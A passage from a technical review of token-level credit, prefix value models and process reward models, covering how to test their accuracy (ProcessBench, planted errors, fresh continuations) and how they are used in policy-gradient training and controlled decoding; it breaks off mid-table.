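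$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{per-prefix}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(x, y_{\le t}) - R\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aggregate}} = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(x, y_{\le t}) - R\Big)^2.$$

Within one training example, every prefix is trained toward the same final score. When a prefix has several continuations, the best fit to the per-prefix loss is the expected score at that prefix, so the learned values can differ between prefixes. The main difficulty is noise when each prefix has only one recorded continuation.

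The aggregate loss removes that demand at the cost of uniqueness. In the toy model, it is zero whenever

$$V(A) = a, \quad V(\text{A-G}) = 2 - a, \quad V(\text{A-H}) = -a,$$

with a separate free number $b$ for the responses that begin with B. A could have a value of −5 and B a value of 5. The true values don't even minimise the loss. Along A-G they average 0.9 instead of 1, and along A-H they average 0.4 instead of 0.

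A lookup table initialised at zero and trained by gradient descent would end with values of 2/3 for both A and B, whatever their success rates. A neural network may well learn different values for them, but that would come from how it generalises, because the loss doesn't require the values to differ. The resulting function is closer to a set of token rewards fitted to an average than to the prefix value defined by expected outcomes.

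Hu and colleagues nevertheless obtained better responses with the aggregate loss. They used the values to adjust a frozen model's next-token probabilities,

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid s)\,e^{\beta V(s \oplus y)},$$

and scored the responses with a separate reward model. Each figure covers 100 prompts.

| Values used | Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3 1.7B, general requests | Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests | Llama 3.2 1B, general requests |
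|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Per-prefix loss | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Aggregate loss | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

Part of this advantage may come from stronger steering. After A, the true values of G and H differ by 1, but the aggregate solutions make them differ by 2. In a response of $T$ tokens, the gap at the last token would be $T$ times too large. At the paper's default of $\beta = 1$, larger gaps change the probabilities more. Tuning $\beta$ separately for each loss would show how much of the advantage remains.

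The paper also offers evidence that the aggregate values are more accurate. They varied much more within a response than the per-prefix values, which changed mainly near the start. To check that this variation was meaningful, Hu and colleagues inserted nonsense phrases, filler and repeated sentences into responses and compared the values at the inserted tokens with those at the other tokens. When they inserted nonsense halfway through a response, the 1.7B Qwen model's values on one dataset were 4.80 standard deviations lower at the inserted tokens with the aggregate loss, and 1.28 lower with the per-prefix loss.

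This test is unsuitable for prefix values. The nonsense remains in the response, so the expected score should fall when it appears and stay low afterwards. A value that dropped once, halfway through, would give a result of about −1, because half of the other tokens would also have low values. A drop three quarters of the way through would give −1.73, and the per-prefix model's result there was −1.68. A score that recovers after the bad passage, as a token reward should, does better on this test. The results are reasonable evidence that the model trained with the aggregate loss detects poor passages, but not that it estimates expected outcomes better.

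Their main proposal is to steer only where the base model is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results, and steering all of them could make responses worse. One plausible reason is that the values are noisy, and a wrong score can do harm at a position where the base model already had a good choice.

A loss on totals can avoid some of the arbitrariness if it comes with a further condition. Kang and Oh provide one in preference-based value optimization, their method for control tasks, which matches totals pair by pair. For text, the total reward implied by their Q-values would be

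$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big], \qquad V(s) = \max_y Q(s, y),$$

with $V$ equal to zero after the last token. The maximum supplies the missing condition. In the toy model, an exact fit would make H worse than G by 1 after either opening and make A and B equally good, since both allow a perfect finish. Those are the right comparisons for an optimal writer. The level of $V(A)$ would still be free, because raising the Q-values of G and H after A by the same amount changes no total.

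The method is therefore better suited to choosing the best next action than to estimating the expected score of a draft. Kang and Oh tested it on simulated robots, using preferences between 25-step segments. On eight manipulation tasks with 1,000 preference labels, replacing the usual bootstrapped loss improved all three algorithms they tried. They suggest that bootstrapping amplifies the reward model's errors as it passes them from step to step, while a loss on whole trajectories spreads them out.

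## Checking whether the credit is right

No dataset records the true credit of every token, so a check on token rewards or prefix values has to rely on indirect evidence. Five tests are useful, roughly in order of cost:

1. Compare the scores of complete responses with held-out labels.
2. Cut the responses short and repeat the comparison.
3. Plant a known error in a good response and see where the score falls.
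4. Use the scores to find the first wrong step in solutions that experts have marked.
5. Sample fresh continuations from a prefix and compare their success rate with its predicted value.

### Accuracy on complete responses

If a test on complete responses finds wrong totals, some of the token rewards that add up to them must also be wrong. Passing the test gives no information about how the totals are divided among the tokens. In the toy model, the bad potentials give A a reward of −1 and B a reward of +2, but every complete response still has the right total, so their accuracy on this test is perfect.

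The same gap appeared in practice when Gao and colleagues used five reward models based on Qwen3 0.6B to select complete solutions and to locate errors in ProcessBench.

| Reward model | Correct solutions selected | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 21.2% | 30.6 |
| Implicit PRM | 25.1% | 25.4 |
| DPO log-ratios | 26.3% | 27.8 |
| Q-RM | 27.1% | 38.2 |
| IPVRM | 28.1% | 39.1 |

EndoRM, which takes token rewards from an ordinary fine-tuned language model, was the worst at selecting solutions but better than Implicit PRM and DPO at locating errors. Jia and colleagues found a similar reversal with a 7-billion-parameter model. SCAN, which learns from filtered continuation results, selected a correct solution more often than PQM (54.2% versus 52.0%) but had a lower F1 score for locating errors (29.1 versus 38.1).

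### Accuracy on half-finished responses

We can detect the bad potentials by cutting the responses in half. We draw two toy responses from the policy, keep the pair if their scores differ, and count a tie between their first tokens as half right. After one token, exact prefix values identify the better response in 75% of these pairs, while the bad potentials do so in only 25%.

No model can beat 75% here, because the second token is still unknown. On real data we don't know the ceiling, so an accuracy of 80% could be mediocre or close to the best possible. The test also checks only the order of the values, so scores of 0.51 for A and 0.50 for B would get the same accuracy as the true values of 0.8 and 0.3.

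Length can also distort the comparison. Half of a long response is longer than half of a short one, so a model that simply favours long prefixes may do well. Cutting both responses after the same number of tokens removes this difference in length. If different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses, a reward model could also do well by recognising which model wrote each one, so it helps to include pairs in which the same model wrote both.

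### Planted errors

Planting an error in a response shows whether a score changes in the right place. Nikulkov tested this with a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers in which 10 replaced 8. The TCRM score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, while an ordinary reward model's outputs were noisy throughout. In an algebra solution whose third step wrongly went from $2y = 2$ to $y = 2$, the TCRM score stayed level for the first two steps and fell at the third.

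A token reward should recover after an error, while a prefix value should stay low unless the continuation policy is likely to correct the mistake, and a weakest-link label never recovers. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, propose a score that recovers only when a later step repairs the error:

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

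Here $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the probability that the step breaks valid reasoning, and $\beta_t$ is the probability that it repairs invalid reasoning. If $p_{t-1}$ is 0.1, a step with $\alpha_t = 0.05$ and $\beta_t = 0.8$ raises it to 0.815. A tester should therefore decide in advance what the correct curve looks like.

Planted errors also tend to be surprising words, so the test needs harmless changes for comparison. Nikulkov scored several answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" had the highest final score. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but the score partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be accurate. In "It is Rome", the score fell over the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome".

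Nikulkov reads this last curve as a preference for direct answers, which would explain the initial fall. The sharp rise is harder to reconcile with a prefix value. A competent writer would almost certainly continue "It is" with "Rome", so the expected score should already reflect that. If a token $y$ has probability $p$ after prefix $s$, its advantage is

$$A(s,y) = (1-p)\big[Q(s,y) - \bar Q_{\text{other}}(s)\big],$$

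where $\bar Q_{\text{other}}$ is the average expected score over the other tokens. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the advantage can't exceed $1-p$ in size. In the toy model, G has probability 0.8 after A and an advantage of +0.20, exactly at the limit. A word with probability 0.99 can have an advantage of at most 0.01.

This limit can be used to check filler words without labels or continuations. The check assumes that the probabilities come from the same policy as the values. TCRM's values refer to the mixture of writers in its training data, and its scores can fall outside 0 to 1, so the rise at "Rome" is a warning sign but doesn't prove an error.

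### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its problems come from GSM8K, MATH, and two collections of harder competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open language models wrote the solutions, and one of them divided every solution into steps of similar scope.

Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training then marked the earliest error in each solution or judged every step correct. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The final set has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 from each of the other sources.

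Scoring starts with two accuracies. One is the share of erroneous solutions in which the model finds the exact first wrong step, and the other is the share of correct solutions in which it reports no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{error}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{error}} + a_{\text{correct}}}.$$

Accuracies of 30% and 90% give an F1 score of 45, below their ordinary average of 60. A model that accepts every solution scores zero.

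Reward models often output numbers on an arbitrary scale, so the tester needs a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. For such models, Zheng and colleagues choose the cutoff that gives the highest F1 score on GSM8K and use it on all four parts. For models trained to classify steps, they use the predictions directly.

The cutoff affects the score even when the credit is exact. Suppose each token in the toy example is a step, H is an error, and each of the four responses is tested once. A cutoff of zero flags B as an error because its advantage is −0.25. The test then rejects the correct response B-G and places the error in B-H one step too early, so the F1 score is 50. A cutoff of −0.27 separates B from both occurrences of H (advantages −0.80 and −0.30) and raises the score to 100.

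A cutoff that works on short solutions can also do badly on long ones. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps in the GSM8K part and 8.7 in the OlympiadBench part. If a model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it will accept about 77% of correct solutions at the shorter length and 64% at the longer. Some of the decline on harder problems may therefore come from solution length.

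Step correctness is also different from prefix value. Among solutions that reached the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. If a flawed step usually leads to the right answer, its prefix value should stay high, even though the step is labeled wrong in ProcessBench. Low F1 scores on the harder parts of ProcessBench are therefore weaker evidence against a value model than against a model of step correctness, but they still show that the model can't be relied on to find errors.

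### Comparing ProcessBench results

In Nikulkov's comparison, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on step labels averaged an F1 score of 78.3, compared with 44.9 for TCRM and 43.2 for the best Implicit PRM, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. Size explains little of this gap, because the 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen model scored 73.5. But both Qwen models started from a base specialised in mathematics, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of step labels alone.

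TCRM's 1.7-point lead over Implicit PRM depends on what the average includes. For each model, Nikulkov used the GSM8K part to choose both the cutoff and one of three formulas for turning prefix scores into step scores, then counted that part in the average. Excluding GSM8K from the average, TCRM scores 36.9, the same Implicit PRM scores 33.6, and a version of Implicit PRM without the reference model scores 37.8. The evidence that TCRM is better at locating errors is therefore weak.

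The method of reading credit from a model had a much larger effect. When Nikulkov applied attention-based credit to the mathematical TCRM model, the average fell from 44.9 to 24.7.

Results from different papers are not comparable, even when the papers test the same method. The next table gives average F1 scores for Implicit PRM and for the method each paper proposes.

| Base model | Implicit PRM | Proposed method |
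|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 44.9 (TCRM) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 (IPVRM) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 (IPVRM) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.9 | 37.6 (weakest link) |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 32.5 | 40.2 (weakest link) |

The first two rows don't show that TCRM is better than IPVRM, because the base models differ in size and family, and the training data and scoring rules also differ. The similarity between the two rows for Llama 3.2 3B is superficial, because Implicit PRM scored 39.9 on GSM8K and 22.9 on Omni-MATH in Gao and colleagues' tests, but 54.8 and 12.4 in Jia and colleagues' tests.

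Scoring rules can change the results within a single paper. When Gao and colleagues scored each step by its own log-ratios instead of the whole prefix's, Implicit PRM on Qwen3 0.6B rose from 23.8 to 25.4, but the DPO model overtook it, rising from 23.2 to 27.8. IPVRM gained 7 points. A fair comparison needs the same base model, training data and scoring rule, with a cutoff chosen on data outside the test set.

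### Agreement with fresh continuations

The most direct test of a prefix value is to let the continuation policy finish the response many times. If $n$ continuations of a prefix succeed with probability $q$, the standard error of the measured success rate is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. For the difference between two prefixes with $n$ continuations each, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q_a(1-q_a) + q_b(1-q_b)}{n}}.$$

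Near $q = 0.5$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$, so reducing it to 0.01 requires $0.5/0.01^2 = 5{,}000$ continuations per prefix. If each continuation has 500 tokens, comparing two prefixes takes 5 million tokens. Even then, a true difference of 0.02 is two standard errors from zero, so a test at the usual 5% significance level would miss it about half the time.

To detect a difference 80% of the time at that level, one needs roughly the following numbers.

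| True difference near 0.5 | Continuations per prefix |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 390 |
| 0.05 | 1,600 |
| 0.02 | 9,800 |
| 0.01 | 39,000 |

A and B, with values of 0.8 and 0.3, need only about a dozen each. This method is therefore practical for checking major decisions, but not the credit of every token.

Pooling prefixes takes fewer samples than checking each one separately. For example, one could sample a single continuation from each of 2,400 prefixes with a predicted value of 0.6. If the predictions are right on average, about 60% will succeed, with a standard error of 0.01. This checks calibration for the group, but it can't detect errors that cancel within it. A model that predicts 0.6 for every prefix would pass if the true values were 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half.

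When prefixes from different questions are pooled, a score can also get a high AUC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a policy solves half of the questions 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever prefix it starts from. A score that only separates these two halves would have an AUC of 0.80 without containing any information about the prefixes. Gao and colleagues' AUC of 0.64 for IPVRM comes from branches of many different questions, so part of it may reflect question difficulty. Comparing only prefixes of the same question would remove this effect.

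The same calculation helps explain the reported correlation of 0.02 between token signals and outcomes. If exact token advantages had a standard deviation of 0.01 and were unrelated to the values of the prefixes before them, their correlation with single outcomes would be about $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. A better test would be to choose tokens with large predicted effects and sample many continuations from just before and just after each one.

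The continuations must also come from the policy whose values are being tested. Zheng and colleagues criticise step labels derived from continuations partly because a label that is right for one model may be wrong for another.

### Learning how reliable a value is

Training labels from continuations have the same sampling noise. With 16 continuations, a prefix whose true value is 0.5 has a measured success rate with a standard error of 0.125. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore train a model, BetaPRM, to predict both a value and a measure of its reliability. They represent the unknown success probability $q$ by a Beta distribution and the number of successes $K$ out of $N$ by a binomial distribution:

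$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\kappa,\ (1-\mu)\kappa\big), \qquad K \mid q \sim \text{Binomial}(N,q).$$

The mean $\mu$ is the predicted value, and the concentration $\kappa$ is high when the model is confident. Averaging over $q$ gives the probability of each possible count, and training maximises the probability of the observed count. The examples below have $N = 16$ and $\mu = 0.8$.

| Concentration | Probability of 13 successes | Probability of 8 successes |
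|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 40$ | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| $\kappa = 4$ | 10.4% | 3.4% |

A confident prediction has a lower loss than a less confident one if the count is close to 80%, and a higher loss if the count is far away. The model can therefore reduce its loss by lowering $\kappa$ for the kinds of prefix on which its predictions tend to be wrong. A low $\kappa$ represents uncertainty about a prefix's value, which is different from uncertainty about the outcome. If the model could predict with certainty that A's value is exactly 0.8, $\kappa$ should be very high there, even though A still fails one time in five.

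With enough data, the prediction that minimizes cross-entropy loss against $K/N$ is the true success probability, because the loss is the negative binomial log-likelihood divided by $N$, apart from a constant. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that ordinary training forces a model to fit the noisy ratio, and the main new information is $\kappa$.

An extra loss term, proportional to $|\mu - K/N|\,\kappa$, penalizes confidence $\kappa$ when the prediction $\mu$ differs from the observed ratio $K/N$. It also lowers $\kappa$ when the prediction is exactly right, because the ratio varies by chance. With 16 continuations and a true value of 0.5, the ratio differs from the true value by about 0.10 on average. The learned $\kappa$ is therefore safer for ranking predictions by reliability than as a literal measure of uncertainty.

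Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM by using it to choose among 16 solutions to each math problem. Across four base models, its average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than that of a standard process reward model. The standard model chose the solution with the highest average step score, while BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for each step with high uncertainty, so the gain combines the effects of the new loss and the new selection rule. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the standard model, which suggests that the gain came more from using the reliability estimate in selection than from better step scores.

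The estimate can also save computation. In the adaptive method, the model scores a small batch of solutions and stops if the lower confidence bound of the best one exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. Otherwise, it returns to a weak or uncertain step in a competing solution and samples new continuations from the prefix before that step. The method used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and gave higher accuracy.

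Fresh continuations can also test the reliability estimates. Among prefixes with the same predicted value, measured success rates should be closer to the prediction when $\kappa$ is high. The test is worth repeating on unfamiliar kinds of responses, because a model may assign high $\kappa$ to wrong predictions on text unlike its training data.

### Signs of false credit

Several common faults leave recognisable patterns in the scores.

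| Sign | Test that exposes it | Result if the credit is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on formatting | Plant harmless changes to headings, tags or line breaks | Little change in the scores |
| Scores that track length | Compare prefixes of different lengths that have the same success rate in fresh continuations | Similar scores |
| Jumps on filler words | Compare each token's credit with the limit of $1-p$, and insert neutral phrases | Little credit for predictable words |
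| Collapse when the reasoning style changes | Locate the first error in the same solutions rewritten in another style | A similar F1 score |

Gao and colleagues suspect that Implicit PRM has the last fault. It was trained on solutions with tags such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, while ProcessBench solutions have a different format. The model was fairly good at selecting tagged solutions but poor at finding errors in ProcessBench. This fits their explanation, but the task changed along with the format. Adding the tags to ProcessBench solutions without changing the mathematics would separate the two effects.

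Prefix values that rise with length also need checking. A longer prefix may be closer to a correct answer, but running sums of log-ratios tend to grow with length even without such progress. Sampling continuations from the prefixes shows whether the longer ones lead to correct answers more often. The same method can test whether formatting deserves credit, since a heading might help the policy organise the rest of its solution. If the success rate is the same with and without the heading, any reward for it in a prefix value is false credit.

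## Using token credit and prefix values in training and decoding

A policy-gradient update multiplies the log-probability gradient of each sampled token by a number $c_t$:

$$\sum_t c_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

A positive $c_t$ makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Prefix values can enter $c_t$ in three ways:

1. **Added reward.** The learner adds $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ to each token's reward, and $c_t$ is the sum of all rewards from token $t$ onwards.
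2. **Baseline.** The learner subtracts the value of the prefix from the final score, so $c_t = R - V(s_t)$.
3. **Direct advantage.** The learner uses $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ or $Q(s_t, y_t)$ as $c_t$ and ignores later rewards.

### Baselines and one-step credit

Adding value differences as rewards has almost the same effect as subtracting a baseline, because the intermediate values cancel:

$$R + \sum_{k=t}^{T}\big[V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\big] = R + V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_t).$$

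If $V$ is zero after the last token, as a potential must be, this equals $R - V(s_t)$. Errors in $V$ then add noise but no bias. With the wrong value of −1 for prefix A, the signals for G and H after A are 2 and 1. The correct value of 0.8 gives 0.2 and −0.8. The gap between G and H is 1 either way, so the expected gradient is the same.

A learned value model often scores the complete response too. If $V(s_{T+1})$ is close to $R$, the sum is about $2R - V(s_t)$, which counts the outcome twice. If training also penalises drift from the reference model, this has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Any error in that final score also becomes part of what the policy maximises. Setting the final value to zero avoids both problems.

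*Beyond Imitation* (2025) finds the same baseline term for rewards computed from a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities. Li and colleagues expect potential-based reward shaping to speed up PPO. Since this shaping leaves exact advantages unchanged, any speedup must come from better advantage estimates.

The cancellation fails for other kinds of added reward. *SCAR* keeps each response's total unchanged, but a segment's Shapley value depends on the text after it, so its rewards can bias PPO in the same way as attention-based credit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories. With a bonus of 0.01 per token, 101 extra tokens add 1.01 to the reward, which is more than a correct answer adds if it scores 1.

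*Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the usual guarantee requires the potential to stay fixed while the policy trains. A simple policy gradient is less sensitive to changes in the potential, because the intermediate potentials still cancel in the sum over a response if the same version of the model scores all its tokens.

If $c_t$ is only the one-step credit $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the final outcome no longer enters the signal for earlier tokens. Exact values give the right advantages, but the bad values of −1 for A and 2 for B would train the policy to write B, no matter how many responses it sampled. Value errors that add noise when $V$ is used as a baseline therefore bias one-step credit. PPO's advantage estimator can be set anywhere between using $V$ as a baseline and using one-step credit.

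One-step credit also changes the update when it sums to zero over a response. For example, subtracting the average credit in A-H from both tokens leaves +0.525 for A and −0.525 for H, so training still moves their probabilities in opposite directions.

### A frozen value model as critic: DVPO

Decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, uses a frozen model's values directly as advantages. The value model learns from scored responses by several language models, with the loss

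$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_t + \gamma Q_\phi(\tau, s_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) - Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, y_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where it is the response's score. The extra input $\tau$ is a sample of the same policy's answers to other questions, which should help the model predict how that policy would continue. PPO then trains the policy with $\hat A_t = Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, y_t)$ and needs neither a reward model nor a trainable critic.

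Huang and colleagues subtract no baseline. In the toy model, A and B would have signals of 0.8 and 0.3. Both are positive, so each update makes the sampled token more likely, and A gains on B only on average. Omitting the baseline makes the gradient estimate noisier but doesn't bias it if the Q-values are exact. Errors in $Q_\phi$ do bias it, since no actual outcome corrects them.

For preference pairs, a variant sets the final score to +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. A prefix's value is then the chance that a response starting with it wins minus the chance that it loses, against the responses it is paired with in the data. If the toy policy generated both responses and a Bradley-Terry judge compared them, A and B would have values of +0.12 and −0.12. Their order is correct, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.23. With Mistral 7B, value models trained on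 these labels ranked 67.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64.5% for models trained on a reward model's scores.

The paper's equivalence lemma assumes that this frozen model and a critic derived from a reward model are both within a small error $\epsilon$ of the current policy's true values. The two are then within $2\epsilon$ of each other, so similar policy gradients are to be expected.

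The assumption is doubtful for two reasons. First, other models wrote the training responses, and the loss takes the next token from those responses, so unless $\tau$ corrects for this, training fits the values of the policies that wrote them. Second, the assumed error bound applies to the dataset, while the gradient averages over prefixes that the current policy writes.

A critic trained during PPO gets no new human judgements, but unlike a frozen model, it learns from how the current policy continues each prefix. The paper acknowledges that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot, and suggests refreshing the value model periodically.

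The benchmark results are better than the lemma would lead one to expect. The figures below are win rates in percent.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard: PPO | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DVPO | AlpacaEval 2: PPO | AlpacaEval 2: GRPO | AlpacaEval 2: DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
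| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 42.6 |

DVPO leads in every comparison, though its leads over PPO with the 8B base model are negligible. Frozen values therefore seem good enough for training runs of this size. The paper also reports that DVPO's value model ranked held-out responses more accurately than PPO's critic (68.1% against 60.6% with Llama). That test favours DVPO because the responses came from a fixed dataset, whereas PPO's critic had learned to predict outcomes for responses from its own policy.

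The DVPO paper claims that the method uses 30–40% less memory and 30–45% less time than PPO. The measured savings fall within these ranges, except for memory with the 8B model. DVPO used 33.6% less memory and 43.5% less time per step with the 3B model, and 23.4% less memory and 31.7% less time with the 8B model. Most of the memory saving comes from not training a critic. GRPO doesn't train one either, so DVPO used only 2–6% less memory than GRPO. Nikulkov's frozen TCRM critic had similar savings over PPO, but the training signal still included the actual final score.

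### Values from the policy itself: GN-IVO

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, also from ICLR 2026, need no separate value model. Their method, GN-IVO, relies on the fact that a prefix's soft value equals the running sum of the optimal policy's log-ratios, plus a constant for the prompt. Training has four steps:

1. Sample $K$ responses to a prompt from the current policy and score them with a reward function.
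2. Cut all the responses at the same random position.
3. Divide each prefix's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Call this ratio $\rho_i$.
4. Adjust the policy so that each prefix's share of the ratios matches its response's share of the exponentiated rewards.

The loss for the last step is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}}.$$

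The prompt's constant is the same in every ratio, so it cancels. Suppose a group contains A-G and B-H, the cut comes after the first token, and $\beta = 1$. The weights are 0.731 and 0.269, but both ratios start at 1, so their shares are equal. The update therefore makes A more likely and B less likely. Groups containing A-H and B-G have the opposite effect, but they are rarer.

Choi and colleagues prove that their objective recovers the soft values up to a constant. The proof uses the weights $e^{R_i/\beta}$, but the implementation divides each weight by the sum of the weights in its group. With groups of two and $\beta = 0.1$, minimizing the first-token loss would give A a probability of 0.750 instead of the 0.727 given by the exact soft values. Larger groups reduce this difference.

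The results in mathematics are modest. With Llama 3.1 8B, GN-IVO solved 42.5% of the AMC 2023 problems, against 35.0% for GRPO. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so the difference is three problems. On OlympiadBench, GN-IVO scored 17.3%, below GRPO's 18.8%.

Comparing GN-IVO with a one-step version that uses only complete responses is more informative about prefix values. On an assistant task with Llama 3.2 3B, the average reward was 2.01 for GRPO, 2.56 for the one-step version and 3.37 for GN-IVO. On summarisation, the one-step version scored slightly higher than GN-IVO, with 3.40 against 3.35. These are the best test scores from three runs and were measured by reward models, so they probably overstate the gains. GN-IVO still needs a reward function and several responses per prompt, while DVPO needs one response per prompt and a pretrained value model.

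### Reweighting tokens during decoding

Prefix values can also steer a model whose weights stay frozen. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, multiply each candidate token's probability by the exponential of the value of the prefix it would create:

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V(s \oplus y)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. In the toy model, the base probabilities of A and B are equal, so the new probability of A is $\sigma(\lambda[V(A) - V(B)])$. With $\lambda = 1$, four kinds of value all rank A above B but give quite different probabilities for A.

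| Kind of value | Gap between A and B | Probability of A | KL divergence at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value ($\beta = 1$) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.025 |
| Expected score | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.030 |
| Hinge with a margin of 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.111 |
| Log-odds of success | 2.23 | 0.90 | 0.375 |

The scale of the learned values therefore matters as well as their order. Using log-odds shifts the first-token distribution about 15 times as far from the base model, in KL divergence, as using soft values does. Tuning $\lambda$ can correct the average strength of the shift, but no single $\lambda$ can correct values trained with a hinge loss, because that loss can produce the same gap for small and large differences in value.

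The right scale depends on the objective. Soft values exactly reproduce the optimal policy for the KL-penalised problem, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) also shows. Expected scores solve TDPO's narrower problem, in which the base model writes everything after the next token. To sample only successful responses, the decoder should multiply by the probability of success itself, which gives A a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.3) = 0.73$ and matches the hinge only by coincidence.

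Mudgal and colleagues train their value model either on Monte Carlo targets or, in CD-Q, on a bootstrapped target that averages over all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q can therefore learn the base model's values from responses by other models, which DVPO's loss can do only with help from $\tau$. At the toy prompt, CD-Q's target would be the correct 0.55 even if every response in the data began with B, provided the estimates for A and B were right.

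They also tested a blockwise method, which samples several short continuations and keeps the one with the highest value. This method uses only the order of the values, so if it sampled two one-token continuations, it would write A 75% of the time under all four kinds of value in the table.

When the goal was longer responses, blockwise CD-Q with 6 candidates did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete responses. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token steering improved results little, while the blockwise method improved them substantially but still fell short of best-of-$K$. Noisy values may explain this, since CD-Q identified the preferred response in 63.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.9% for the reward model it learned from.

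Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, steer with token rewards. This is reasonable, because $V(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, so $V(s \oplus y)$ and $V(s \oplus y) - V(s)$ give the same probabilities. Their reward model is a language model $\pi_r$ whose summed log-probabilities fit the preference labels. The decoder samples from

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid s)\,\pi_r(y \mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

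Xu and colleagues prove that $\log \pi_r$ can represent any reward for complete responses, but the decoder normalises at every token, so it may not reach the intended distribution. In the toy model with $\beta = 1$, a perfect $\pi_r$ gives A and B equal probability, because each has one good ending and one bad one. The decoder then leaves A at 0.5, when it should raise it to 0.61 because the base model finishes A well more often. DPO log-ratios avoid this problem because they are measured against the reference model.

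GenARM still performed well in practice. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses in 48.0% of comparisons with a DPO-trained model, and the DPO model's in 45.1%. ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished responses, won only 24.4% of its comparisons with DPO and often produced gibberish in longer responses. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q, which extends each candidate before scoring it, took 130.5 seconds. A user can also combine reward models for several goals and change their weights without retraining, an approach that *UniARM* (2026) develops further.

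Small errors in the learned value can accumulate when it steers decoding token by token. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, two tokens are equally good, but the learned value $V$ is slightly too high after one of them. If $e^{V}$ is 10% too high, the decoder picks that token 52.4% of the time. Its count is then about one standard deviation too high over 400 tokens, and nearly five over 10,000. A value that reflects each token one step late is useless for steering, because it is the same for every candidate token.

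Their remedy, VGB, lets the decoder delete tokens as well as add them, so it can still undo a bad choice if the value drops only later. It outperformed simpler sampling methods on bracket matching and on writing Python test cases. They also prove that errors don't build up if the learned function is the exact value function for some other reward. DPO log-ratios have this property when the decoder steers the reference model used in DPO, since they satisfy the sum-to-one condition at every prefix.

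### Choosing a value and detecting over-optimisation

These results suggest different values for different uses.

| Use | Suitable value | Main requirement |
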